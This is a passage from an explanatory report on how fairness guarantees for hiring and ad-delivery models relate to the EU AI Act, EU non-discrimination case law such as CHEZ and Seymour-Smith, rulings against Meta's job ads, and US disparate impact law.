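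The targets left other gaps. Of every 10,000 advertisements covered, 830 could exceed the limit for sex by any amount, and 1,900 could exceed the limit for race. The targets counted advertisements regardless of size, so Meta could have concentrated on small advertisers and made no changes to some of the largest campaigns. The limit also applies to a difference rather than a ratio, which makes it loose for small groups. An advertisement could pass even if Black users made up 12% of the eligible audience and received 4% of the views. Because the comparison started from the eligible audience, it could not detect a disparity caused by the advertiser's choice of area.

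The court's oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, the settlement no longer obliges Meta to meet the targets or to let a reviewer check them.

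## What the EU AI Act requires on bias

The EU's AI Act requires the company behind a hiring model to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, act on what it finds and keep records. Unlike Meta's settlement, the Act doesn't specify a metric, a numerical limit or an outside reviewer, so the company chooses the metric and the limit itself.

In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticise the Act's lack of quantifiable fairness metrics and argue that the resulting ambiguity creates a liability risk that would deter investment. Companies have reason to worry about this, but a single metric for every system would probably have been worse. Equal selection rates and equal precision generally conflict when base rates differ, and the Act covers exam marking, credit scoring and border control as well as hiring.

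### Who has to comply, and when

The duties on bias apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, creditworthiness checks and decisions about welfare benefits. As *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains, the classification depends on what people use a system for. The same language model can be part of a high-risk system when it screens CVs but not when it summarises meetings.

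Most of the duties fall on the provider. The Act defines a provider as an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The definition covers systems for the organisation's own use, so an employer that trains its own screening model is both provider and deployer. An employer that buys one is normally only a deployer.

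An employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a CV screener can also become a provider, because it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate and give the employer the technical access needed for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

The original Act already contained this duty to cooperate. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026) amended the Act to spell out the duty in more detail. It also postponed most of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for systems listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028.

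Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor that launches a hiring model in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could therefore sell it for years without meeting the requirements below.

### What a guarantee would contribute

Article 9 requires a risk management system. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights", reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the AI system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose.

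A Seldonian algorithm fits this wording well. The user writes down the metric before training, and the limit and δ together make a probabilistic threshold. But the algorithm can't show that the metric and threshold suit the purpose. A provider that requires an impact ratio of 0.8 with 95% confidence still has to explain why it chose that ratio for that job. Article 9 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as customers moving the cut-off to an untested level.

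Article 10 is the main provision on bias, and the 2026 amendment left its key points unchanged. Under Article 10(2)(f), providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm health or safety, affect fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". Under point (g), they must take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases they find.

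A fairness constraint is a plausible measure under point (g). It is much less useful for the examination under point (f), which concerns the data. A model can pass a fairness test that uses biased labels, as in the earlier example of managers who overlooked suitable women, so the provider also has to find out who produced the labels and how.

The safety test can also help with another part of Article 10, which requires data with "appropriate statistical properties" for the groups the system will be used on. If a test needs 3,700 people per group and the provider has records of only 400 women, it has too little data to support the fairness claim for women. The Act does not define "appropriate", so this sample-size calculation gives the provider a specific figure to cite in its technical documentation.

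The Act also separates validation data, which developers use to tune a model, from testing data, which they use to evaluate it independently before launch. The safety data D2 count as testing data as long as developers don't use them to search for a model. A team that keeps adjusting its model until it passes on D2 loses both the independent evaluation and the guarantee.

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Fairness constraints contribute little to either and can lower accuracy. Limiting the gap in error rates between groups is still useful alongside a separate accuracy test, because overall accuracy can be high even when results for a small group are poor. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after launch to reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into later inputs. A guarantee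 for the model at launch doesn't cover changes from later learning.

Providers must prepare technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, including the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts" and all test reports, dated and signed. This could make failed attempts harder to hide. If a provider tested twenty candidates before one passed, the file should contain twenty reports, and an authority could check whether the provider had divided δ by twenty. A dishonest provider could leave reports out, but that would break a specific rule.

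The file should also state the exact formula, the type of bound and the number of people in each group, so that an inspector can interpret the guarantee. The public has no general right to see the file. Authorities that enforce fundamental rights law can request it through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

Article 72 requires post-market monitoring. Providers must collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use to evaluate its "continuous compliance". A guarantee from training is only a starting point, because applicants and models change. The betting test described earlier is better suited to monitoring, but a vendor needs its customers' hiring records to run it. The Commission was going to set a binding template for monitoring plans. Since the amendment, it only has to publish guidance and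 a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

In a thesis on bias and the Act, Deman (2026) also counts human oversight (Article 14) and the right to an explanation (Article 86) among the provisions most central to bias. A fairness guarantee is of almost no use for either. For example, a bound on women's selection rate does not explain why the model rejected a particular woman.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

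A provider that tests for ethnic bias needs data on ethnicity, but EU data protection law forbids organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An employer that tests only for sex or age bias needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, but not a special exception.

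The original AI Act had an exception for bias testing, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a replaces it with one that also covers deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. This matters for an employer that buys its screening model and wants to run a safety test on its own applicants.

Everyone who relies on Article 4a may do so only "exceptionally" and where the processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must also meet all of these conditions:

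1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The organisation limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives or accesses the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
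6. Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

A provider can argue convincingly that synthetic data would not be enough, because a confidence bound calculated from invented applicants is not reliable for real ones. Anonymised data are harder to rule out. Once the provider has the model's decisions, the safety test needs only each person's group and outcome, not their name, so a regulator could reasonably ask why the provider kept anything more.

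The fourth condition makes outside checks difficult. One solution to repeated attempts was for an auditor to hold the safety data, but an organisation relying on Article 4a can't simply hand over a file of applicants' ethnicities. A vendor that wants to monitor its model across many employers has the same problem. Each employer could calculate its own selection rates and share only the totals, provided the groups are large enough that nobody can identify individuals.

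If a provider has deleted the group data, nobody can repeat its original test, and a new version of the model may require new data collection. The provider should at least keep the counts and the signed test report.

Article 4a allows the organisations it newly covers to test for bias, but the paragraph that extends the exception to them states that it "does not create any obligation" to detect or correct bias. For example, an employer that buys a model may check it for ethnic bias, but Article 4a does not require the check. Providers of high-risk systems still have their separate duty under Article 10.

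The wording changed after data protection authorities objected. The original Act required the processing to be "strictly necessary", but the Commission's proposal of November 2025 required only that it be "necessary". In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor accepted the aim of correcting bias but called for "strictly necessary" to be restored. They also wanted the wider exception limited to cases where bias could have sufficiently serious effects.

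The legislature restored the strict necessity requirement for everyone and applied all six conditions to the newly covered organisations. It only partly met the other objection. Those organisations can use the exception only for biases likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination. This limits the exception, but there is no separate test of seriousness, and "a negative impact on fundamental rights" could cover many kinds of bias.

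In the recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, the European Parliament and Council describe bias correction as a substantial public interest. Their example is risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences, which can exclude certain groups from public services even when the tools are not high-risk. They also wanted to let providers prepare early, so the exception is available well before the duties begin in December 2027.

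### How standards create a presumption of conformity

A provider can decide for itself how to meet the Act's broad requirements or follow a harmonised standard. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the Commission's request. National standards bodies comment and vote on a draft before CEN and CENELEC publish the final version.

A published standard gains special legal effect only when the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard and cites only those that accurately reflect the law. Authorities then presume that a provider that follows a cited standard meets the legal requirements it covers. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that this shifts the burden of evidence, because the provider can point to a method the Commission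 has already evaluated instead of defending its own in detail.

The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, and an authority can still show that a particular system fails to meet them. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) stresses that organisations remain fully responsible for meeting the legal requirements.

The standards are late. Slides published by the Council of the EU give an original deadline of April 2025, which the Commission later moved to August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures the two organisations agreed on in October 2025, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises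 its work, and a provider could follow it without adopting any particular fairness metric.

### The draft standard on bias

The draft standard prEN 18283, on managing bias in AI systems, matters most for fairness constraints. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the standard covers bias testing, fairness metrics and measures to reduce bias, in support of Article 10(2)(f) and (g). The draft standard on data quality refers to prEN 18283 in its binding text, so providers that follow the data standard will also have to take account of prEN 18283.

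CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that European trade unions responded to a working draft circulated in March by proposing more guidance on mitigating bias. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a listing by the German standards body, shows a draft for comment dated November 2026 but not whether the public consultation has opened. A draft creates no presumption of conformity, so an employer can't yet rely on it.

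The draft probably won't contain a universal limit such as an impact ratio of 0.8. According to DIN's summary, it covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This suggests that providers will at least partly specify how much bias is too much. The draft standard on risk management takes the same approach. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, according to a summary by BSI, the British standards body.

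Bisconti and Galisai defend this division of work. They argue that a general AI standard can't set thresholds that make sense in every sector, because an error rate acceptable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the methods and evidence, while sector standards set the thresholds. They also suggest requiring confidence intervals for important metrics. A high-confidence guarantee would fit easily into such a scheme, unlike a single test result with no stated uncertainty.

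The word "unwanted" is a weak point in the summary because Article 10 covers biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination, whether or not the provider objects to them. A vendor that specifies only equal error rates could sell a model that has a low impact ratio for women but no bias the vendor specified as unwanted. According to the summary, the draft "includes" this kind of bias, which leaves room for others. If the final text does not cover other kinds, the Commission should refuse to cite it in support of Article 10, or should cite it only in part.

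### Why a conforming system can still discriminate

Even a complete and officially cited bias standard would not create a presumption that a system complies with non-discrimination law. The presumption from a harmonised standard concerns the AI Act's own requirements, and the Act defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that a system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. The EU's equality directives are separate laws, and the Act contains no rule that a conforming system satisfies them.

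A vendor that follows a cited standard, explains its choice of equal error rates and documents a successful safety test may well have met its duties under the AI Act. If an employer uses the model and it still shortlists far fewer women than men, a rejected woman can sue the employer for indirect discrimination. The vendor's paperwork may help the employer justify the disparity, but the court doesn't have to presume anything from it.

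The AI Act's design requirements apply mainly to the provider and start before launch, while a discrimination claim is usually against the employer and concerns what happened to actual applicants. Providers of hiring software do their own assessment, which may have had no outside check, since among the systems in Annex III only biometric ones currently involve an independent assessment body.

The Act may still make discrimination cases easier to bring, because it requires providers to create evidence that often doesn't exist today. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025) is a guide for the public bodies that promote equality and support victims of discrimination. It covers how these bodies can use technical documentation, including performance data, and lists ambiguous thresholds and the use of statistical evidence in court among the remaining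 challenges.

### Who decides how much bias is too much

Critics object that private standards bodies should not settle questions of fundamental rights. *Standardised bias?* groups the problems under feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. An engineer can measure the gap in selection rates between two groups, but deciding how large a gap a society should tolerate is a political and legal judgement, and the committee that drafts the standard is not elected.

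Secrecy makes this worse. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in AI standards. A civil society organisation had complained about how little the standards bodies must disclose about the individuals involved (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025). The Commission replied in detail, but the Ombudsman still wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency, and sent a letter asking for a meeting before 16 June 2026 (Anjinho, 2026).

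Defenders of standards reply that the legislature has already made the fundamental choices, and that standards turn those choices into something companies can carry out and inspectors can check. Without standards, Bisconti and Galisai argue, each provider would have to invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors would have to evaluate evidence that is hard to compare. There are also checks on the drafters. Consultants appointed by the Commission compare each clause with the law, national bodies vote, and trade unions and other groups can comment. The Commission makes the final decision on whether to cite a standard, and providers don't have to use one.

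This is a convincing case for common test methods. Requiring everyone to report a confidence bound and the number of attempts would be a big improvement on current practice, and a technical committee is well placed to write that rule. The case is weaker on how large a disparity is acceptable. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* observes that European standards typically avoid hard normative questions, and the drafts on bias and risk seem to do the same. If so, the critics are right that elected lawmakers won't set the limit, but the vendor will set it instead of the standards committee, at least until a court or regulator disagrees.

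Standards for particular sectors could narrow the vendor's choice, as Bisconti and Galisai propose. Hiring would be a difficult sector to start with, because a standard for recruitment software would have to set thresholds for the whole EU, and InfoJobs could not find suitable thresholds for every job on its own platform.

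## What EU courts ask when discrimination is alleged

If a woman sues an employer for discrimination after a model rejected her application, a national court hears her claim under the laws that implement the EU's equality directives, not under the AI Act. If the court is unsure what a directive means, it can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets the law and leaves the facts to the national court.

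In a claim of indirect sex discrimination, the claimant first identifies an apparently neutral practice and a group to compare with her own. She must then establish facts suggesting that the practice puts women at a particular disadvantage. If she succeeds, the burden of proof moves to the employer, which must disprove the disadvantage or show that the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A satisfied fairness constraint is most useful as evidence about the disadvantage and has much less bearing on the other steps.

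### The neutral practice

One of the most important rulings on these steps is *CHEZ*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union issued in July 2015. In a mainly Roma district in Bulgaria, the electricity company CHEZ had mounted the meters on pylons, six to seven metres up, where customers could hardly read them. In other districts the meters were less than two metres from the ground. CHEZ said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Ms Nikolova, who ran a business in the mainly Roma district, complained of discrimination.

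The Court held that a practice is "apparently neutral" if it looks neutral at first glance. A rule about districts with a lot of recorded tampering would qualify, and the claimant would not have to prove that CHEZ adopted it for ethnic reasons. A hiring model that scores CVs without using the applicant's sex would normally qualify too. Satisfying a fairness constraint is not evidence at this step, because the step concerns the form of the practice and not its results.

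The employer should still pay attention to how the claimant describes the practice. If she challenges the whole hiring process, including the recruiters' review of the shortlist, a guarantee for the model covers only part of what the court will examine.

Although Ms Nikolova was not Roma, the Court held that the directive protected her because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. In a fairness metric, she would have counted as a non-Roma customer, so her high meter would have reduced the measured gap between the groups.

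### Whom to compare

Suppose an employer uses one model to fill two jobs. For job X, 800 men and 200 women apply, and the model selects half of each group. For job Y, 200 men and 800 women apply, and the model selects a fifth of each group.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Job Y | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 1.00 |
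| Both jobs | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 0.59 |

Women do worse overall because most of them applied for job Y, which was harder to get. If they chose that job freely, and the claimant says the model scored her unfairly for it, the court should probably compare the men and women who applied for job Y. But if the employer's software had steered women towards job Y, a comparison within each job would leave out the steering she is complaining about.

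With δ at 5%, the employer could have enforced either version of the constraint and had a valid proof. Choosing the right comparison is a legal judgement about the practice and the people it affects, which the proof can't settle, so at this step a satisfied constraint is weak evidence at best.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, propose a statistic that at least makes the choice visible. Conditional demographic disparity compares the make-up of the rejected group with that of the selected group, among people who share some attribute R:

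disparity = women's share of those rejected − women's share of those selected

For the two jobs combined, women are 740 of the 1,300 people rejected (57%) and 260 of the 700 selected (37%), a disparity of 20 percentage points. If R is the job applied for, the disparity is zero for each job, because women make up 20% of both the rejected and the selected applicants for job X, and 80% of both for job Y.

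Wachter and colleagues want courts to see such figures as a standard starting point and then decide for themselves which attributes are legitimate, rather than have developers fix that choice in the code beforehand. *CHEZ* shows why this division of work is sensible. Within each district, the company treated Roma and non-Roma customers identically, so the disparity conditional on district would have been zero. But the Court of Justice held that all the company's customers in an urban area were in principle in a comparable situation, whichever district they lived in.

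Some of the Court's later rulings are harder to reconcile with this. According to Wachter and colleagues, the Court has sometimes required "a specific concrete comparison" instead of a general one. In *Jyske Finans*, the claimant objected to extra identity checks for a car loan, which were based on country of birth. The Court refused to presume that this rule disadvantaged a particular ethnic group. In a case about a language requirement for a job, a Swedish court accepted a broader comparison between Swedes and everyone else, but found the requirement justified.

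Overall selection rates can also hide a disadvantage. Suppose that 200 men and 800 women apply for one job, and the model selects 60% of the men and 50% of the women. For another job, 800 men and 200 women apply, and it selects 40% of the men and 20% of the women. The overall rate is 44% for both sexes, but women are selected at a lower rate for each job. *Co-designing for Compliance* therefore calls for a monitoring tool that compares results by job, by company and across the whole platform. An employer that checked only the overall rate would have no useful evidence to show a woman who applied for the second job.

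### How large the disadvantage must be

EU law sets no general numerical threshold for discrimination. The usual starting point is *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999), which concerned a British rule requiring two years' service before employees could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition. The Court of Justice told the British courts to ask whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could meet it, and said these figures did not appear to show that.

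Women met the condition at 0.89 times the rate of men, so the rule would have passed the American four-fifths benchmark. But the rule excluded 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men, so women were 38% more likely to be excluded. The Court recommended looking at the proportions who could and could not meet the condition. It did not explain how to weigh the two ratios against each other.

The court added that a smaller gap could be enough if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period. Meeting a 0.8 limit may therefore not be safe. A model that selects 40% of men and 32% of women satisfies the constraint exactly, but its 8-point gap is almost as large as the 8.5 points in *Seymour-Smith*. If the gap lasts for years, a court could well find a particular disadvantage.

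The figures in other cases are women's share of the people a rule disadvantaged. Wachter and colleagues describe rulings in which that share was 80% to 89%, and an adviser to the Court who thought 60% would probably be "quite insufficient". The share depends on how many women there were to begin with, which is why the Court warned in *Seymour-Smith* against relying on the number of people affected. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, the model rejected 50 men and 62 women, so women were only 55% of the people rejected, although their impact ratio was 0.76.

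More often, the Court uses phrases such as "far more" and "considerably more". In *CHEZ*, the Court of Justice made the test somewhat easier for claimants by ruling that a particular disadvantage does not have to be serious or obvious. A minor harm can therefore count, but the claimant still has to show that the practice particularly disadvantages people in the protected group.

A fairness constraint is relevant evidence at this step. If the selection rates of men and women are nearly equal, and the employer has compared the right people, the claimant loses her most obvious statistical argument. A constraint on error rates is less relevant because it allows a large gap in selection rates, although the employer can use the error rates later in trying to justify that gap.

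Under *Seymour-Smith*, the national court must also check that the statistics cover enough people and do not reflect chance or a short-term effect. A confidence bound from a safety test on 3,700 men and 3,700 women is much better evidence on sample size and chance than a single ratio from a few dozen applicants, but it does not show whether the result will last. The Court also allowed judges to consider statistics compiled after a rule takes effect, so a claimant can challenge a certificate from before launch with two years of actual hiring results.

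### When the employer has to prove its case

Under the directives, the claimant must first establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that there has been discrimination. The employer must then prove that there was no breach. Statistics are only one way to create the presumption. Wachter and colleagues list three others: a common-sense assessment, circumstantial evidence, and situation testing, in which matched applicants apply for the same job (although courts disagree about whether to admit it). Any of them can be enough, so a good score on a fairness metric does not prevent the burden of proof from shifting.

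In *Centrum voor gelijkheid van kansen en voor racismebestrijding v Firma Feryn NV* (2008), the Court of Justice held that a director's public statement about hiring was enough to create a presumption of direct discrimination. The director of Feryn, which sold and installed garage-style doors in Belgium, had said that the company could not employ "immigrants" as fitters because customers did not want them in their homes. Belgium's equality body sued without naming any rejected applicant, and the case involved no statistics.

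Feryn could rebut the presumption by showing that its actual recruitment practice did not match the statement. An employer that uses an algorithm could likewise draw on its hiring results. A record of real decisions, such as figures from continuous monitoring, would be more persuasive than a high-confidence guarantee, because the guarantee covers a training procedure and the judge wants to know what this employer did. Even good results may not be enough, since the national court decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

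A lack of transparency can shift the burden of proof to the employer. In *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss* (1989), a Danish union challenged pay supplements that the manufacturer Danfoss based partly on mobility, training and length of service. Employees could see that men earned more on average, but not how the company calculated the supplements. The Court held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, a woman need only show that women's average pay is lower across a relatively large number of employees. The employer then has to prove that the system does not discriminate.

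*Danfoss* concerned pay, but the argument applies just as easily to a hiring model that nobody can explain. A rejected applicant who learned that women were selected at a much lower rate than men could ask the court to shift the burden of proof to the employer on that basis alone. A constraint on selection rates, unlike one on precision or error rates, helps the employer here because it removes the average difference on which the applicant's request depends.

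*Danfoss* also gives employers reason to be careful about labels. The Court said that Danfoss could not justify using "mobility" to reward the quality of people's work if women systematically received less, because it was "inconceivable" that women's work should generally be less good. An employer whose records rate 50% of men and 30% of women as suitable may face similar scepticism. Even if it shows that its model treats the suitable men and women alike, the court may ask why the ratings differ so much.

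Applicants rarely have the figures needed for these arguments. In *CHEZ*, the Court of Justice repeated that national courts must make sure that a company's refusal to disclose information does not undermine the directive. CHEZ had said that tampering was common knowledge and had not produced its evidence, and the Court allowed the Bulgarian court to take that into account. A court is therefore likely to give little weight to an advertised fairness guarantee if the employer won't disclose the formula, the sample size or the number of attempts.

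### Justifying a disparity

If the disadvantage is established, the employer can still win by justifying the practice, but merely saying that it is useful is not enough. In *Seymour-Smith*, the British government defended the two-year rule by arguing that it encouraged employers to recruit. The Court accepted this as a legitimate aim but rejected "mere generalisations" as proof that the rule would achieve it.

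CHEZ also had legitimate aims in preventing fraud and protecting people from dangerous connections. But the Court of Justice said the company had to prove that the tampering had happened, how extensive it was, and why a major risk remained some 25 years later. High meters probably discouraged tampering, so they were appropriate, but it was much less clear that they were necessary. The Bulgarian equality body said other electricity companies had moved their meters back to a normal height and used different methods against fraud. Even if nothing else worked as well, the national court had to weigh the harm to residents against the company's aims.

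An employer might use a hiring model to find applicants who will do the job well. Satisfying a fairness constraint is not evidence that this aim is legitimate or that the model serves it. The employer needs evidence that the scores predict performance in this particular job, and labels that reflect more than past judgements.

A fairness constraint is weak evidence of necessity. An employer that trained a model to reach a ratio of 0.8 can show that it made some effort to reduce the gap, but another model might have reached 0.95 with the same accuracy. The training records may even help the claimant if they show that the employer found such a model and didn't use it. A result of "No Solution Found" is not much stronger evidence for the employer, because there may have been too little data to certify a fairer model.

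### When an algorithm discriminates directly

An employer can defend a disparity when the alleged discrimination is indirect, but generally not when it is direct. The limited exceptions include genuine occupational requirements, lawful positive action and a wider set of justifications for age. Whether a court classifies an algorithm as directly or indirectly discriminatory can therefore decide the case.

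*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2023) argues that algorithmic bias is often direct discrimination. Many lawyers treat it as indirect because developers usually leave the protected characteristic out of the inputs, but a model may still use a feature that is practically equivalent to that characteristic, or reproduce the prejudice of the people who made the decisions it was trained on.

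Equal group outcomes are not a general defence to such a claim. Suppose a model lowers the scores of graduates of women's colleges and raises those of other women, so that it selects 50% of men and 50% of women. The model exactly satisfies a constraint requiring equal selection rates. But the higher scores for other women do not help a woman who lost a place because she attended a women's college, and she can still claim that the model treated her less favourably because of her sex.

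*CHEZ* supports part of this argument. The Court of Justice held that the company's practice would be direct discrimination if ethnic origin had determined the decision to adopt it, even though non-Roma people also lived in the district. To rebut a presumption of discrimination, CHEZ would have to prove that it relied exclusively on objective factors unrelated to ethnic discrimination. Few companies could prove that about a neural network, and equal selection rates would not prove it.

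The argument has limits, because almost every feature in a CV has some correlation with sex. If each one made a model directly discriminatory, employers would lose the chance to justify criteria that the job requires. In *CHEZ*, the court described a neutral criterion as one that relies on factors "different from and not equivalent to" the protected characteristic. A preference for applicants without career breaks falls more heavily on women, but many women have had no break and some men have had one, so it fits better under indirect discrimination. Attendance at a women's college is much closer to being equivalent to sex.

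A recent case about Danish housing policy also depends on this distinction. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025) summarises the ruling of 18 December 2025. Danish law requires some estates to reduce their share of public family housing, and selects them partly by whether "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half of the residents for five years. The European Database of Asylum Law's *CJEU* explains that the Court found the law may be direct or indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin. Agence Europe's *Public housing in Denmark* adds that the answer depends on the circumstances, which the national court has to assess. Developers who use similar categories can't assume that a court will treat those categories as neutral just because they don't mention ethnicity.

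Developers can check a model for unequal treatment even when its selection rates are equal across groups. Ferrara describes an "Equal Treatment Inspector", which calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict people's protected characteristic from those contributions. If the predictions are better than chance, the contributions differ between groups.

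This would probably detect the model that marks down women's colleges, which a test of selection rates would miss. But it could also flag a model that applies the same rule to everyone. If men in the sample have more years of experience, experience will contribute more to their scores, and the second model can use that to predict their sex. The result is a good reason to investigate but, by itself, weak evidence of direct discrimination.

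### Whether numbers are better than intuition

Wachter and colleagues call the EU's flexible approach "contextual equality" and think it is worth keeping. The acceptable level of disparity may depend on the harm, on whether it falls on a minority and on a country's history of injustice. No fixed metric can account for all of this.

In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), Weerts and co-authors compare the value judgements behind fairness metrics with the Court's reasoning, and find that computer scientists and judges both often leave these judgements unstated. For example, an employer that enforces equal error rates has assumed that its records of who was suitable are fair. A judge who finds that "considerably more" women lose out has decided what difference is too large without giving a figure.

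These are good reasons not to decide a case by a metric, but intuition is a poor substitute for measurement. Intuition was enough against Feryn because a director announced the policy in public. An applicant rejected by a model usually sees only her own result and may never suspect discrimination. Wachter and colleagues also make this point, and add that vague standards help people who want to discriminate, because they can pick whichever metric makes their system look good. In training materials on European case law, Equinet (2022) calls equality data, meaning statistics about protected groups, "a powerful tool" for protecting complainants.

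Courts could therefore require each group's selection rates, overall and within each plausible comparison, with confidence bounds, in every case about an algorithm. Judges would still decide which comparison matters and whether the employer has a good justification. The main risk is that they would start treating a particular number as a safe limit, as has partly happened with the four-fifths rule in the United States.

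### Two rulings on Meta's job advertisements

Equality bodies have used statistics in this way against Meta. The campaign group Global Witness placed ads for real jobs on Facebook in several countries in 2022 and 2023. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% for jobs such as preschool teacher.

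On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated on grounds of sex when showing job advertisements to Dutch users. The algorithm learned from users' clicks, which could reinforce stereotypes, and Meta failed to rebut the presumption of discrimination. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. The Institute's opinions are not binding, but this one is a useful guide to how a court might reason.

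The choice of comparison mattered here as well. If one advertisement of each kind had received the same number of views, women would have accounted for about 44% of the total. A constraint on that overall share could have left the system unchanged, even though it showed women very few mechanics' jobs. Meta's American housing settlement used separate measurements for each advertisement, and a similar constraint on job advertisements would have been much better evidence for Meta.

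France's independent rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes its finding that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender". The French body, like the Dutch one, classified this as indirect discrimination, although the quoted wording sounds like a description of direct discrimination. Meta had acknowledged in the Dutch case that data on gender could be part of the algorithm. Under the argument of Adams-Prassl and co-authors, a court might classify the same system as direct discrimination, and better statistics about its overall results would then help Meta much less. Meta rejected the French ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

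## What US federal law makes of the numbers

Disparate impact is the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. A rejected applicant can sue over it under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination. As in Europe, she shows a disparity, and the employer then tries to justify it. If the employer succeeds, she can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

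Satisfying a fairness constraint helps an employer most in the argument about the disparity, but even there, guaranteeing an impact ratio of at least 0.8 doesn't settle the matter. The federal government has been abandoning disparate impact since April 2025, but applicants can still sue over it.

### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

The Supreme Court first recognised these claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements kept out more Black workers than white ones, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it read Title VII as forbidding practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

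The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department opinion mentioned earlier, argues against this doctrine but gives a useful history of it. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court made disparate-impact claims harder to win. Most cannery workers at an Alaskan salmon company were nonwhite, and most of its other workers were white. The Court held that this contrast was not enough and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused it. The workers also had to persuade the court that the company's justification failed.

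The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII and reversed the ruling on justification, but it kept the requirement to identify a specific practice.

### The three stages

At the first stage, the applicant has to identify a "particular employment practice" and show that it disproportionately harms people of her race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A guarantee is most useful at this stage because, under the 1991 Act, an employer that shows the practice does not cause the disparity does not have to justify it. A bound on selection rates is relevant evidence if it covers the jobs and applicants in dispute. A bound on error rates is much less relevant, since the earlier shortlist with equal error rates still had an impact ratio of 0.76.

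The applicant also has to separate the model's effect from other influences, such as where the employer advertised and whom the recruiters preferred. She may have no way of knowing which of several hundred features lowered women's scores. The Act helps her a little by letting her challenge a decision process as one practice if she can show that nobody can separate its elements for analysis, as may well be the case with a neural network.

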